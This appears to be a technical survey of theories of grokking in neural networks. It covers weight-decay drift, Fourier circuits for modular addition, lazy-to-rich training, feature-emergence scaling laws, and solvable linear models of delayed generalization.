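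This is good evidence that weight decay sets the delay in this network. As in Gromov's full-batch runs, there was no noise to carry the network over a barrier. But all 27 combinations used the same architecture, initial weights and training equations. The test loss also approached its final level about 25% more slowly than the theory predicted. The component along the directions that Kim had identified at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly still, which indicates that the directions themselves were turning as the network learned features, a change that a linear model cannot describe.

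The length of the delay depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. If the decay acts on the weights directly instead of passing through the momentum, the delay should be $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long, a factor of ten at $\beta = 0.9$. Kim confirmed this only in the linear model. In a more direct test on the same model, Kim stretched the grokking component partway through training without changing any training prediction, and the delay grew by exactly the predicted number of steps. Neither test has been done in networks that learn features.

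### Why smaller weights may generalize

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* states that its theorem concerns only optimization and does not imply that the drift toward smaller weights reduces test error. Test error falls only if the task has a rule that small weights favour.

This works when a model fills in a table from some of its entries. The model represents the table as a product of two matrices. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given table is proportional to the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to the table. Weight decay therefore favours tables built from few patterns. In the paper's experiment, a 20 × 20 table built from three patterns had half its entries hidden. The model fitted the visible entries by about $t = 1$, using many patterns. From around $t = 100$, all but three singular values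 began to shrink, and the other three approached their true values.

For addition, Liu and colleagues give a rougher argument. If the network represents the numbers in an orderly way, the layers above have to distinguish only on the order of $p$ cases, compared with $p^2$ if the representation is random. Good representations should therefore work with smaller weights, though they only count cases and don't calculate the norms.

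Lyu and colleagues show that the same drift can also do harm. When they trained a simple network on a classification task that depends on three inputs out of many, the lazy solution failed to generalize and the later one succeeded. On another task, with a wide margin between classes, the lazy solution was already correct. Test accuracy reached 100% early and then dropped sharply with further training, which they call misgrokking. Weight decay can therefore determine when the solution changes, but the change improves test accuracy only on some tasks.

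### Grokking without weight decay

The most direct objection is that networks also grok without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small model. One input, of very small size $\varepsilon$, reveals whether the label is +1 or −1, and the other $d$ inputs are pure noise. The model multiplies the informative input by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each noise input by a single weight.

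In one experiment there were 400 examples, 360 noisy inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With so many noisy inputs, the model can match most of the training labels by chance, so training accuracy rises quickly. What remains of the training error slowly increases $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, the contribution of the informative input. It follows the S-shaped logistic curve, with a time scale of

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)} = 500,$$

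where $n$ is the number of examples. Starting from $\theta = 0.001$, their formula gives a time of about 4,250 to reach 95% test accuracy with no weight decay at all. A weight decay of 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. The general solution here has the larger norm: to bring $\theta$ from 0.001 to 1, $u$ and $v$ have to grow from about 0.3 to 10 each, while the noisy weights shrink much less in total.

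The drift account fits this example only if its claim is narrowed. Without weight decay, noiseless gradient descent stops when the training loss is exactly zero, so the weights keep moving only while some training error remains. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, considerable error remains because the noisy inputs cannot match the labels exactly, though high training accuracy hides it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* goes further, stating that, to its authors' knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. That is hard to reconcile with Gromov's networks, which learned modular addition with squared error and no weight decay, unless their early fit was also inexact.

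In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain why grokking in classification often seems to need weight decay even though the loss usually never reaches zero. They trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113 with the standard cross-entropy loss, which turns output scores into probabilities using exponentials. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly scaled up the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Once the correct score leads by roughly 16, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the contributions of the others. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, as does the part of the gradient that should keep strengthening the correct answer.

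Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. With the ordinary loss, a network trained on 40% of the addition table had stayed at chance. With the new loss, it grokked without any weight decay, while its weight norm rose substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, and the networks generalized quickly, without a long period of overfitting. On this evidence, grokking does not require falling norms, and the delay in these networks came largely from the part of the updates that only scaled up the scores.

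A defender of the slow-drift account can reply that the scale of a homogeneous classifier's weights doesn't affect which class it predicts, so their direction can still drift toward a large margin while their norm rises. Lyu and colleagues found that their modular-addition network did eventually generalize without weight decay, though less sharply. On this view, there can still be a slow drift after the network fits the training data, but the weight norm is not a reliable measure of progress.

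Another objection concerns the kind of penalty. *Omnigrok* and the theorems use a penalty on the ordinary Euclidean norm, but *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions. According to Gning and Dohmatob, it also shows that a falling Euclidean norm does not always indicate generalization. The argument for a slow drift still works for any weak, smooth penalty, because the network keeps its fit and moves along the manifold in the direction that lowers the penalty. Penalties with kinks need a different proof. The two kinds of penalty can also overlap. In the model with the product $uv$, the ordinary penalty on $u$ and $v$ amounts to one proportional to $|\theta|$, the standard penalty for favouring sparse solutions.

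### How fast the drift can go

The slow equation also limits how fast a network's weights can change. Their velocity is $\lambda$ times a component of the weight vector $w$, so their speed never exceeds $\lambda\|w\|$. Over a time of $0.1/\lambda$, the weights can move by at most a tenth of their norm. A much faster reorganization would need a cause that the theorem doesn't cover.

Kim's run on addition modulo 17 stays within this limit. It used $\eta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.0003$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so one unit of the clock is about 1,700 steps. Test accuracy rose from 50% to 90% between roughly step 7,000 and step 10,500, or about two units, which is slow enough for a steady drift. Kim does not explain the steepness of the accuracy curve, though the threshold built into accuracy could account for some of it.

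The theorem does not rule out a more sudden change, because it assumes that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction that leaves the manifold. This assumption fails where parts of the manifold cross or merge, as they do in the table-completion problem, and how the drift behaves at such points is still unknown. Musat proves that a smooth network's zero-loss set has no such points for almost every choice of training targets. But targets that follow a simple rule are not arbitrary, so they could be among the exceptions.

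The drift is also only sure to end at a local minimum of the norm along the manifold, which may not be the smallest norm available. A network could stop at a memorizing solution while a general solution with smaller weights exists elsewhere, and it would then need noise or larger steps to get there. As the training set grows, the general solution could also go from having the larger norm of the two to having the smaller. The smallest-norm solution would then change abruptly, as at a first-order transition, even though the weights in each run only drift.

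## Gradual growth of a general solution inside the network

A network can also build a general solution gradually while its test accuracy is still flat. On this view, accuracy rises once that solution begins to determine the network's answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence. They worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 and then followed that computation through training.

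Their transformer had one layer with 512 hidden neurons. It trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the addition table, about 3,830 equations, and used all of them at every step. It fitted these equations early, but test accuracy came close to 100% only after roughly 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like turning a dial: to add $b$, turn the dial by $b$ steps. The trained network represents the number $a$ as a position on a circle, through the cosine and sine of the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and treats $b$ in the same way. The attention layer and the hidden neurons then multiply these values to obtain the position of the sum:

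$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The output weights turn the dial back by each candidate answer $c$, which gives $c$ the score

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. But a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At $k = 14$, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, close to the correct answer's score of 1. At $k = 35$, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and four others trained from different random seeds used three or four each.

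Nanda and colleagues checked that the network depends on these waves. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Removing all other frequencies from the outputs lowered the test loss by 70%, while removing the five key frequencies made the network worse than chance.

### The restricted and excluded losses

Once the final algorithm is known, researchers can look for it in partly trained networks. Nanda and colleagues did this with the restricted loss, which measures how well a network would do with the general computation alone. They computed a checkpoint's output scores on all 113 × 113 pairs and used a Fourier transform to write them as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. They then kept only the constant and the 20 terms that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, and calculated the loss from these.

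The excluded loss is instead the loss on the training equations after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five of them would have little effect on the loss. If the network uses the general computation to answer its training equations, removing those frequencies raises the loss.

The two measures divide the main run into three stages:

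| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops sharply | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit here is a group of weights that together carry out one computation. During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes, but the network gradually replaces memorized answers with computed ones. In all five runs, the network finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later stages came at different times.

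The key frequencies are identified from the finished network, which raises a concern about hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the largest value. This method doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, and it produced broadly similar curves. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) adds some independent support. Its analysis of the training dynamics for addition modulo 97 finds frequencies of about 25 to 26, close to the frequency of 25 in the trained network's computation. Neither result predicts when a network will grok, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory that would.

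### Why accuracy rises during cleanup

Before cleanup, the memorized and general parts of the network both contribute to the output scores. They agree on the training equations, but on a new equation the memorized part adds scores unrelated to the right answer, and these can outweigh the general part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) therefore places grokking at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorized one. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than in the full network, so a working general solution was already present but outweighed by the memorized part.

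A rough calculation shows how sharply accuracy can rise as the noise from memorization shrinks. Suppose the general part adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, and the memorized part adds independent bell-curve noise to the scores of all 113 candidates. Accuracy is about 1% when the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and still only 8% when it is 1. It then rises to 31% at 0.5, 91% at 0.25, and 99% at 0.2. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from the last part of the noise reduction.

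This doesn't explain why the test loss, which has no such threshold, also drops sharply. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the removal of memorized weights itself speeds up. While the network still needs these weights to fit its training equations, the loss gradient restores what weight decay takes away. Once the general circuit can fit those equations alone, the memorized weights lose that support. With the settings of this run, weight decay removes 0.1% of a weight at every step, so an unsupported weight would shrink to 1% of its size in about 4,600 epochs. The cleanup stage lasts about that long, so ordinary exponential decay is fast enough to account for the change, although the match is only rough because the loss gradient continues to act.

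*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a later paper, also finds three stages, and in the last, weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies. But in its account, the network already has a "perturbed Fourier representation", a noisy version of the final solution, when this pruning starts. If so, there may never be a separate lookup table for the general solution to replace, which would make it harder to describe grokking as a switch between two states.

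Wang and colleagues raise another limitation of reverse engineering. It reveals which computation a trained network performs, but does not explain why training on these data produces that computation. Explaining this requires a theory of how features change during training.

### Output scale and kernel alignment

Kumar and colleagues, who attribute the delay to a late passage from the lazy to the rich regime, provide such a theory for a very simple network. The network and its target are

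$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i\cdot x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\right], \qquad y = \frac12(\beta_\star\cdot x)^2,$$

where $\beta_\star$ is the direction the network has to find. A large output scale $\alpha$ keeps the network lazy because a tiny change in the weights then changes the output a lot. Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output and multiply the learning rate by $1/\alpha^2$, which keeps the initial speed of learning the same for every $\alpha$. The longer delay at large $\alpha$ therefore isn't just slower training across the board.

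The parameter $\epsilon$ determines how well the initial features suit the task. The fixed kernel of the lazy regime fits some functions much more readily than others. According to the paper's appendix, its strength is $1/D$ for linear functions of the $D$ inputs and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for most quadratic ones. For $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it is 200 times stronger for linear functions. The network therefore first fits a purely quadratic target with linear functions, which match the training examples but predict new ones badly.

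The test loss can be followed exactly through two averages over the neurons, $\bar w$ of their weights and $M$ of $ww^\top$, since

$$f(x) = \alpha\,\bar w\cdot x + \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top M x.$$

A perfect network has $\bar w = 0$ and $M = \beta_\star\beta_\star^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$. In the grokking run, the linear part grew first and raised the test loss. Between about epochs 1,000 and 2,000, $M$ began to align with the target and the linear part shrank, and the test loss then fell. The delay appears in the loss itself, so it cannot result from measuring accuracy instead of loss.

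For other tasks, Kumar and colleagues measure the fit between the initial kernel $K_0$ and the labels $y$ by

$$\frac{y^\top K_0\,y}{\|K_0\|_F\,\|y\|^2},$$

which is high when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels. They tested its importance by keeping the inputs and replacing the labels with patterns that the kernel favours to different degrees. The network learned the most favoured pattern without a delay, grokked the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. Adding a small part of the final solution to the initial weights also removed the early rise in test loss.

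The same control works in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. In Kumar and colleagues' interpretation, weight decay pushes the network out of the lazy regime, while a large output scale keeps it there.

But the theory doesn't fully explain this transformer, whose loss departed from the lazy approximation early in training, long before it grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary to cause delayed generalization. They also give no formula for the training time or sample size at which generalization begins, although Lyu and colleagues prove bounds on the timing in the limit of large initial weights. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the delay varies continuously with $\alpha$, and they don't identify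 a singular point, although *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* calls the change from lazy to rich a "phase transition".

### How features emerge, and how much data they need

A perfect fit to the training set would leave a lazy network no error from which to learn features. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) explains why features still change after the training set has been fitted, for two-layer networks trained on squared error. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small for a perfect fit. The remaining error is proportional to the weight decay, and it carries information about the labels back to the hidden layer.

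Networks with 2,048 neurons, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 71, grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and failed to grok without it. The output weights changed before the hidden weights, as the theory predicts. Useful information can also reach the hidden layer before the output weights finish fitting. Tian uses this to explain why Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay, given a large initial learning rate. Starting the output weights at zero makes the early signal cleaner and sped up feature learning by up to ten times in deeper networks.

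After this lazy stage comes a stage in which each neuron learns on its own. Its weights $w$ climb the energy

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \frac12\left\|\tilde Y^\top\sigma(Xw)\right\|^2,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs, $\tilde Y$ the labels with their average removed, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The energy is large if the neuron's output varies with the correct answer. For addition with an odd modulus, a squared activation and the full table, Tian proves that every local maximum has exactly one frequency. The wave pattern thus follows from the data and the gradient, which addresses Wang and colleagues' question for this model.

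In the final stage, neurons begin to interact. Neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the remaining error peaks only at the missing ones. This lets the network complete its set of features instead of learning the same one repeatedly.

Fewer examples distort the energy landscape and can destroy the general maxima. Tian proves that a random sample preserves them with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its size is at least of order

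$$n \sim d_k^2\,M\log(M/\delta).$$

Here $M$ is the modulus, or more generally the number of elements in the operation table, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the feature. Modular addition has $d_k = 1$, so the required share of the $M^2$ equations falls roughly as $\log M/M$. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this share is 14% for $M = 23$ and 4% for $M = 127$. Some operations in which order matters have features with $d_k = 2$ or 3, which need about four or nine times as many examples. In experiments with various moduli, the smallest share that allowed generalization followed the predicted trend. The theorem guarantees that the general maxima survive, but not that training will reach them.

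### What smooth progress rules out

Nanda and colleagues conclude from their measures that grokking is a gradual process "rather than being a sudden shift". This is good evidence against one version of the first-order account, in which the whole network is stuck behind a single barrier until a rare fluctuation occurs. In that case, there should have been no steady progress before the fluctuation, but the restricted loss started to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss did. They also trained on the full dataset at every step, so there was no batch noise to cause such a fluctuation.

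A first-order transition can also happen in many small steps. *Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), an online survey, compares grokking to the freezing of a supercooled liquid, in which a droplet of crystal forms and grows. If the droplet's radius grows at a constant speed, its volume increases smoothly, in proportion to the cube of time, even though every part of the material is either liquid or crystal.

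A measure computed from the whole network, such as the restricted loss, could fall smoothly even if each neuron specialized abruptly, at different times. Suppose 500 neurons each wait a random time, 4,000 epochs on average, before specializing. About 22% would have specialized after 1,000 epochs, 63% after 4,000 and 86% after 8,000.

Nanda and colleagues also plotted the strength of each key frequency separately, and each grew gradually. But 44 neurons carried frequency 14, so its curve is still an average over dozens of neurons. Wang and colleagues measured individual neurons, which comes closer to a proper test, but their measurements of the larger network cover only four moments in training.

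Abrupt learning isn't good evidence for a barrier either. Nanda and colleagues report that loss dropped steeply even when a network received new examples of five-digit addition at every step and so had nothing to memorize. When they limited the data to 700 examples, the network grokked. They speculate that circuits naturally develop abruptly because each part is useful only when the others are present, so all the parts improve slowly at first and then accelerate together.

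Wang and colleagues' equations for small weights show this acceleration. If a frequency has the same strength $s$ in both sets of input weights and in the output weights, then without weight decay and in suitable units of time,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^2, \qquad s(t) = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0t}.$$

$s$ starts at 0.01 and only doubles by $t = 50$. It reaches 0.1 at $t = 90$ and 1 at $t = 99$, where the approximation for small weights no longer holds. The rise is steep, but there is no barrier or second minimum.

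### Shared features, different dynamics

The gradual accounts agree with Rubin and colleagues' mean-field theory that networks generalize because they learn features. Tian's energy has the same form as the reward in the mean-field theory, but with the labels in place of the discrepancy, so the energy and the reward are the same before the network has learned anything. In both theories, learning a feature weakens the pull toward it. Specialized neurons in the mean-field theory move far from their initial weights, so Tian wrongly describes it as one in which hidden weights barely move.

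In Rubin and colleagues' model of modular addition, a neuron has to cross a barrier to leave the minimum at zero. Tian instead fixes the length of each neuron's weights at 1, so only their direction can change, and the neuron can climb steadily from its random start. This simplification is part of the reason Tian's theory has no barrier near zero. The theory also describes the path of training and, unlike the mean-field theory, doesn't require the network to reach equilibrium.

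Competing solutions reappear in Tian's experiments when data are scarce. On 20% of the addition table modulo 127, training with Adam produced general features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it produced solutions that did not generalize and had much higher energy. The general features were still local maxima of the energy, but no longer the highest ones. Cullen and colleagues combine the two views by using Tian's stages to describe early and late training and treating the memorizing and general solutions as competing basins of the loss.

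## Solvable linear models with smooth weights and a sharp accuracy curve

Delayed generalization also occurs in linear models, which have no hidden features to learn. Their training equations have exact or nearly exact solutions, so we can check directly whether anything inside the model changes abruptly. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) uses such a model to argue that a steep rise in accuracy can result solely from how accuracy is measured.

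### A student that lags on new inputs

The teacher is a list $T$ of $d$ random numbers, which gives an input $x$ the label $T\cdot x$. The student is another such list, $S$. It trains by gradient descent on the squared error over $N$ examples with bell-curve inputs. The error $D = S - T$ has a component along each of $d$ perpendicular directions, and each component shrinks independently:

$$D_i(t) = D_i(0)\,e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}.$$

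Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nu_i$ is the variance of the training inputs along direction $i$. With standard initial weights, the two losses are close to averages over the directions,

$$L_{\text{train}} = \big\langle \nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big\rangle, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \big\langle e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big\rangle .$$

Both losses decay smoothly. The test loss lags because the training inputs happen to vary little in some directions. An error in such a direction barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. But new inputs vary equally in all directions, so the error still adds to the test loss.

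The ratio $\rho = d/N$ controls the size of the lag. When $\rho$ is below 1, only the teacher itself fits the training data exactly, so there is no separate memorizing solution for the student to move away from. When $\rho$ is above 1, a share $1 - 1/\rho$ of the test loss never disappears. That share grows continuously from zero as $\rho$ passes 1, so the final test loss has no jump either.

Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Accuracy is then a function of the loss:

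$$A = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right).$$

A loss of $100\epsilon$ gives an accuracy of 8%. Successive tenfold reductions in the loss raise the accuracy to 25%, 68% and 99.8%. When the loss falls at a steady exponential rate, accuracy therefore stays nearly flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off.

### Two crossings of one threshold

Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to $\epsilon/4$. The training loss gets there first, and the delay lasts until the test loss follows. For a very small tolerance, Levi and colleagues derive

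$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this is $1.228/(0.02\times 0.0858)$, or about 716 steps. Their experiments used $\epsilon = 0.001$, which is not small enough for the formula to be accurate. Solving the loss equations for both crossings gives shorter delays:

| $\rho$ | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy at that step | Test accuracy reaches 95% | Delay | Delay from the formula |
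|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | step 725 | 52% | step 1,160 | 430 | 716 |
| 0.9 | step 2,410 | 17% | step 22,900 | 20,500 | 56,400 |

The delay grows steeply as $\rho$ approaches 1, where the formula diverges.

Larger initial weights also lengthen the delay. Starting the student's weights nine times larger has the same effect as making the tolerance 41 times stricter. *Omnigrok* also found longer delays with larger initial weights, but in this linear model the cause cannot be a late change from lazy to rich training. The linear theory also accurately described a two-layer network with 200 hidden neurons and a nonlinear activation function. That analysis assumes the network's kernel stays fixed, so the agreement does not show that the theory applies to feature learning.

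Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". They are right about the steep rise in accuracy, but the lag is real, because the test loss stays well above the training loss for thousands of steps when $\rho = 0.9$. The model also can't reproduce the validation loss in Power and colleagues' original division run, which rose before it fell. The model's test loss can only fall, at a rate proportional to the training loss.

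*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly reports that how striking grokking looks in general often depends on the choice of metric, and that it looks less remarkable in ordinary loss plots. However, the test loss of Nanda and colleagues' transformer also dropped sharply, so the choice of metric does not explain every steep curve.

### A power law at zero error

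Levi and colleagues do not treat the moment when the loss crosses the threshold as special. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) describes a similar crossing as a phase transition. Its models separate two classes that have a gap between them, so the test error can reach exactly zero.

In the simplest model the inputs are single numbers. Positive examples lie above $c$ and negative ones below $-c$, and both become exponentially rarer farther out. The classifier is a cut-off $b$, which training moves smoothly toward the mean $m$ of the training inputs. If $b$ starts too high, the training error disappears once $b$ drops below the lowest positive training example, $x_{\min}$. New examples can still fall between $c$ and $b$, so the test error disappears only when $b$ reaches $c$. Without regularization the delay is

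$$t_G = \ln\frac{x_{\min}-m}{c-m}.$$

With $c = 0.04$, $x_{\min} = 0.2$ and $m = 0$, the time is 1.6 units. If $m$ happens to be 0.039 instead, the time is 5.1 units. If $m$ is above $c$, the test error never reaches zero. With only two training examples per class, the chance of eventually reaching zero error is 64% for $c = 0.4$ and 8% for $c = 0.04$.

The second model places each class uniformly in a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions. The balls lie on opposite sides of the origin, and the classifier is a plane through the origin that turns as it learns. The test error is the fraction of a ball on the wrong side of the plane. When the plane cuts off a thin cap of depth $\delta$, the cap's base has a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so its volume is proportional to $\delta^{(D-1)/2}\times\delta$. The depth shrinks in proportion to the time left before the plane clears the ball at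 time $t_0$, which gives

$$E(t) \propto (t_0 - t)^{(D+1)/2}.$$

The exponent depends on the dimension $D$ and on how the data are distributed near the surface of the ball. If the density of examples rises toward the surface as $r^{-\xi}$, where $r$ is the distance from it and $\xi$ is between 0 and 1, the exponent becomes $(D+1-2\xi)/2$. Neither the initial weights nor the strength of the regularization affects it.

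Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order, or continuous, transition. In the 2024 journal version, they treat the test error as the order parameter, training time as the control parameter, and the infinite set of test examples as the equivalent of an infinitely large system. The label fits the usual definition because the error reaches zero without a jump and is singular at that point.

But the singularity comes from the sharp edge of the data. The plane turns smoothly through that moment, and there would be no singular point if the classes had bell-curve tails instead of edges. The transition also need not look abrupt. In ten dimensions the exponent is 5.5, so halving the remaining time divides the error by about 45, and the error curve flattens long before it reaches zero.

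### An exponent and a jump in a cellular automaton

Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the exponent on a task that involves predicting the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells, which depends on the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. Their model used a fixed random component to turn each cell's surroundings into features, and training changed only a linear classifier applied to those features. The fitted exponents for three such models were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. The features had an effective dimension between 3 and 3.8, for which the formula for uniform balls gives an exponent of 2 or more. Matching the fitted exponents required $\xi$ values of 1.15, 1.65 and 1.16, and separate estimates from the data gave 1.2, 1.8 and 1.6.

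They consider the agreement reasonable in two of the three cases. But all these values exceed 1, where the derivation no longer applies because a density that rises that steeply toward a surface has infinite total probability. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the formula, and they acknowledge that the condition on $\xi$ might need relaxing.

In another version of the task, where the features contained exactly the two neighbours' colours, the average error jumped by 1/4. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a first-order transition. They attribute the size of the jump to the four possible combinations of neighbours, since all cases with the same combination are reclassified at once. The classifier's weights still move continuously, so even a real jump in the error does not show that the model has moved between two separate states.

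### Random delays without a barrier

Žunkovič and Ilievski also calculated how the delay varies from run to run. In the model with single numbers, the delay depends on the training sample and is shorter with more examples or a wider gap. In the ball model, they assumed many examples and weak regularization, so the weight along the direction that separates the classes settles quickly while the other weights shrink slowly.

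Depending on the random initial weights, the error can disappear during the fast stage or the slow one. The distribution of delays therefore has a spread of short values and a spike at one longer value. In five dimensions, with balls centred at a distance of 2 from the origin, the error disappears in the fast stage for only about 5% of random initial weights. They do not expect the calculation to match real experiments exactly, but the delays they measured in the cell-colour task also usually had two peaks.

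Delays that vary between runs are therefore not enough to show that noise carries a network over a barrier. In these models, repeating a run with the same data and initial weights would give the same delay.

### Data near the edge of separability

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found a linear classifier whose delay can grow without limit. The label depends on one input coordinate, and the other $d$ coordinates are noise. They show that this is equivalent to a task in which every point has the same label and the classifier computes $S\cdot x + b$. The general solution relies on the constant $b$, while memorizing uses the noise weights $S$. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio between them,

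$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-b}{\sigma\|S\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$ and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise.

The outcome depends on whether some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. For a large number of random points, such a plane exists when $\rho = d/N$ is above 1/2 but not when it is below. Above 1/2, $S$ and $b$ grow together indefinitely and accuracy stops short of 100%. Below 1/2, $S$ settles at a finite length while $-b$ keeps growing as the logarithm of time, so accuracy approaches 100%.

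The long delays occur when $\rho$ is just below 1/2, where the final length of $S$ is very large and strong noise lets $S$ reach it early. The constant $b$ then has to catch up, and because it grows only logarithmically with time, the wait increases exponentially with $\sigma\|S\|$. In a simplified model with two training points and very strong noise, moving $\rho$ from 0.49 to 0.499 makes the wait for 95% accuracy about 50 times longer. The delay grows without bound only if $\rho$ approaches 1/2 and the noise keeps increasing.

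This model reproduces more of the original phenomenon than the regression model does. The test loss rises before it falls. With plain gradient descent, accuracy starts rising immediately, but with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, accuracy stays near 50% for a long time before rising.

The transition at 1/2 is continuous, although Beck and colleagues write that the memorizing and general solutions "exchange stability" there, which sounds first-order. The loss is convex, meaning that on a straight line between two parameter settings, it never rises above the higher of its values at the two ends. No barrier can therefore separate two minima. The final accuracy doesn't jump either, since it is still close to 100% just above 1/2. The long wait is critical slowing down, the slow response of a system near a continuous transition.

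Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general happens near such critical points. As support, they cite the long delays that Power and colleagues found near the smallest workable training set. They also list Rubin and colleagues' theory as an example, but that comparison is weaker because the long wait in a first-order transition comes from a barrier rather than from being near a critical point. Beck and colleagues say they cannot prove the conjecture, and they have not studied nonlinear models.

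Gning and Dohmatob warn that similar learning curves can have different causes. In their model with one informative input, the delay usually occurs because the model learns that input slowly. When the number of noisy inputs approaches the number of examples, a second delay appears because the weights on the noisy inputs shrink slowly and keep spoiling predictions after the model has learned the informative input.

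### How far the linear models reach

Solvable linear models produce both a delay and a sharp accuracy curve without a barrier, so these features alone do not imply two competing states. They also occur outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. It also reports that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs can lengthen the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

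Grokking in modular addition may have a different cause. A linear student whose inputs already suit the task only has to train for long enough. Rubin and colleagues calculate that a network with fixed features would fail on half the addition table however long it trained, so modular addition also requires the feature learning on which Kumar and colleagues base their account. Žunkovič and Ilievski acknowledge that their solvable model leaves out feature learning, which they call "a crucial aspect of the grokking process".

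*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) trained kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between inputs, and had them learn which input features should count. They grokked modular arithmetic much as neural networks do, and their features improved while neither the training loss nor the test loss did. This cannot happen in Levi and colleagues' model, where the test loss is the squared distance between student and teacher, so any progress toward the teacher lowers it.

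## Sample-size threshold and training-time delay

A sample-size threshold and a training-time delay are separate properties, although grokking often involves both. Let $A(n,t)$ be the test accuracy after $t$ steps of training on $n$ examples. There is a threshold if $A(n,\infty)$, the accuracy after unlimited training, is low when $n$ is below some $n_c$ and high when $n$ is above it. A delay concerns how $A(n,t)$ changes with $t$ for a fixed $n$.

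Modular addition appears to have both a sample-size threshold and a training-time delay. Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on different shares of the addition table modulo 113. With 10% or 20% of the table, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50%, they grokked, more slowly with less data, and with 60% or more they generalized immediately. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also reports a threshold in models of about 12,000 parameters, which generalize almost as soon as they memorize.

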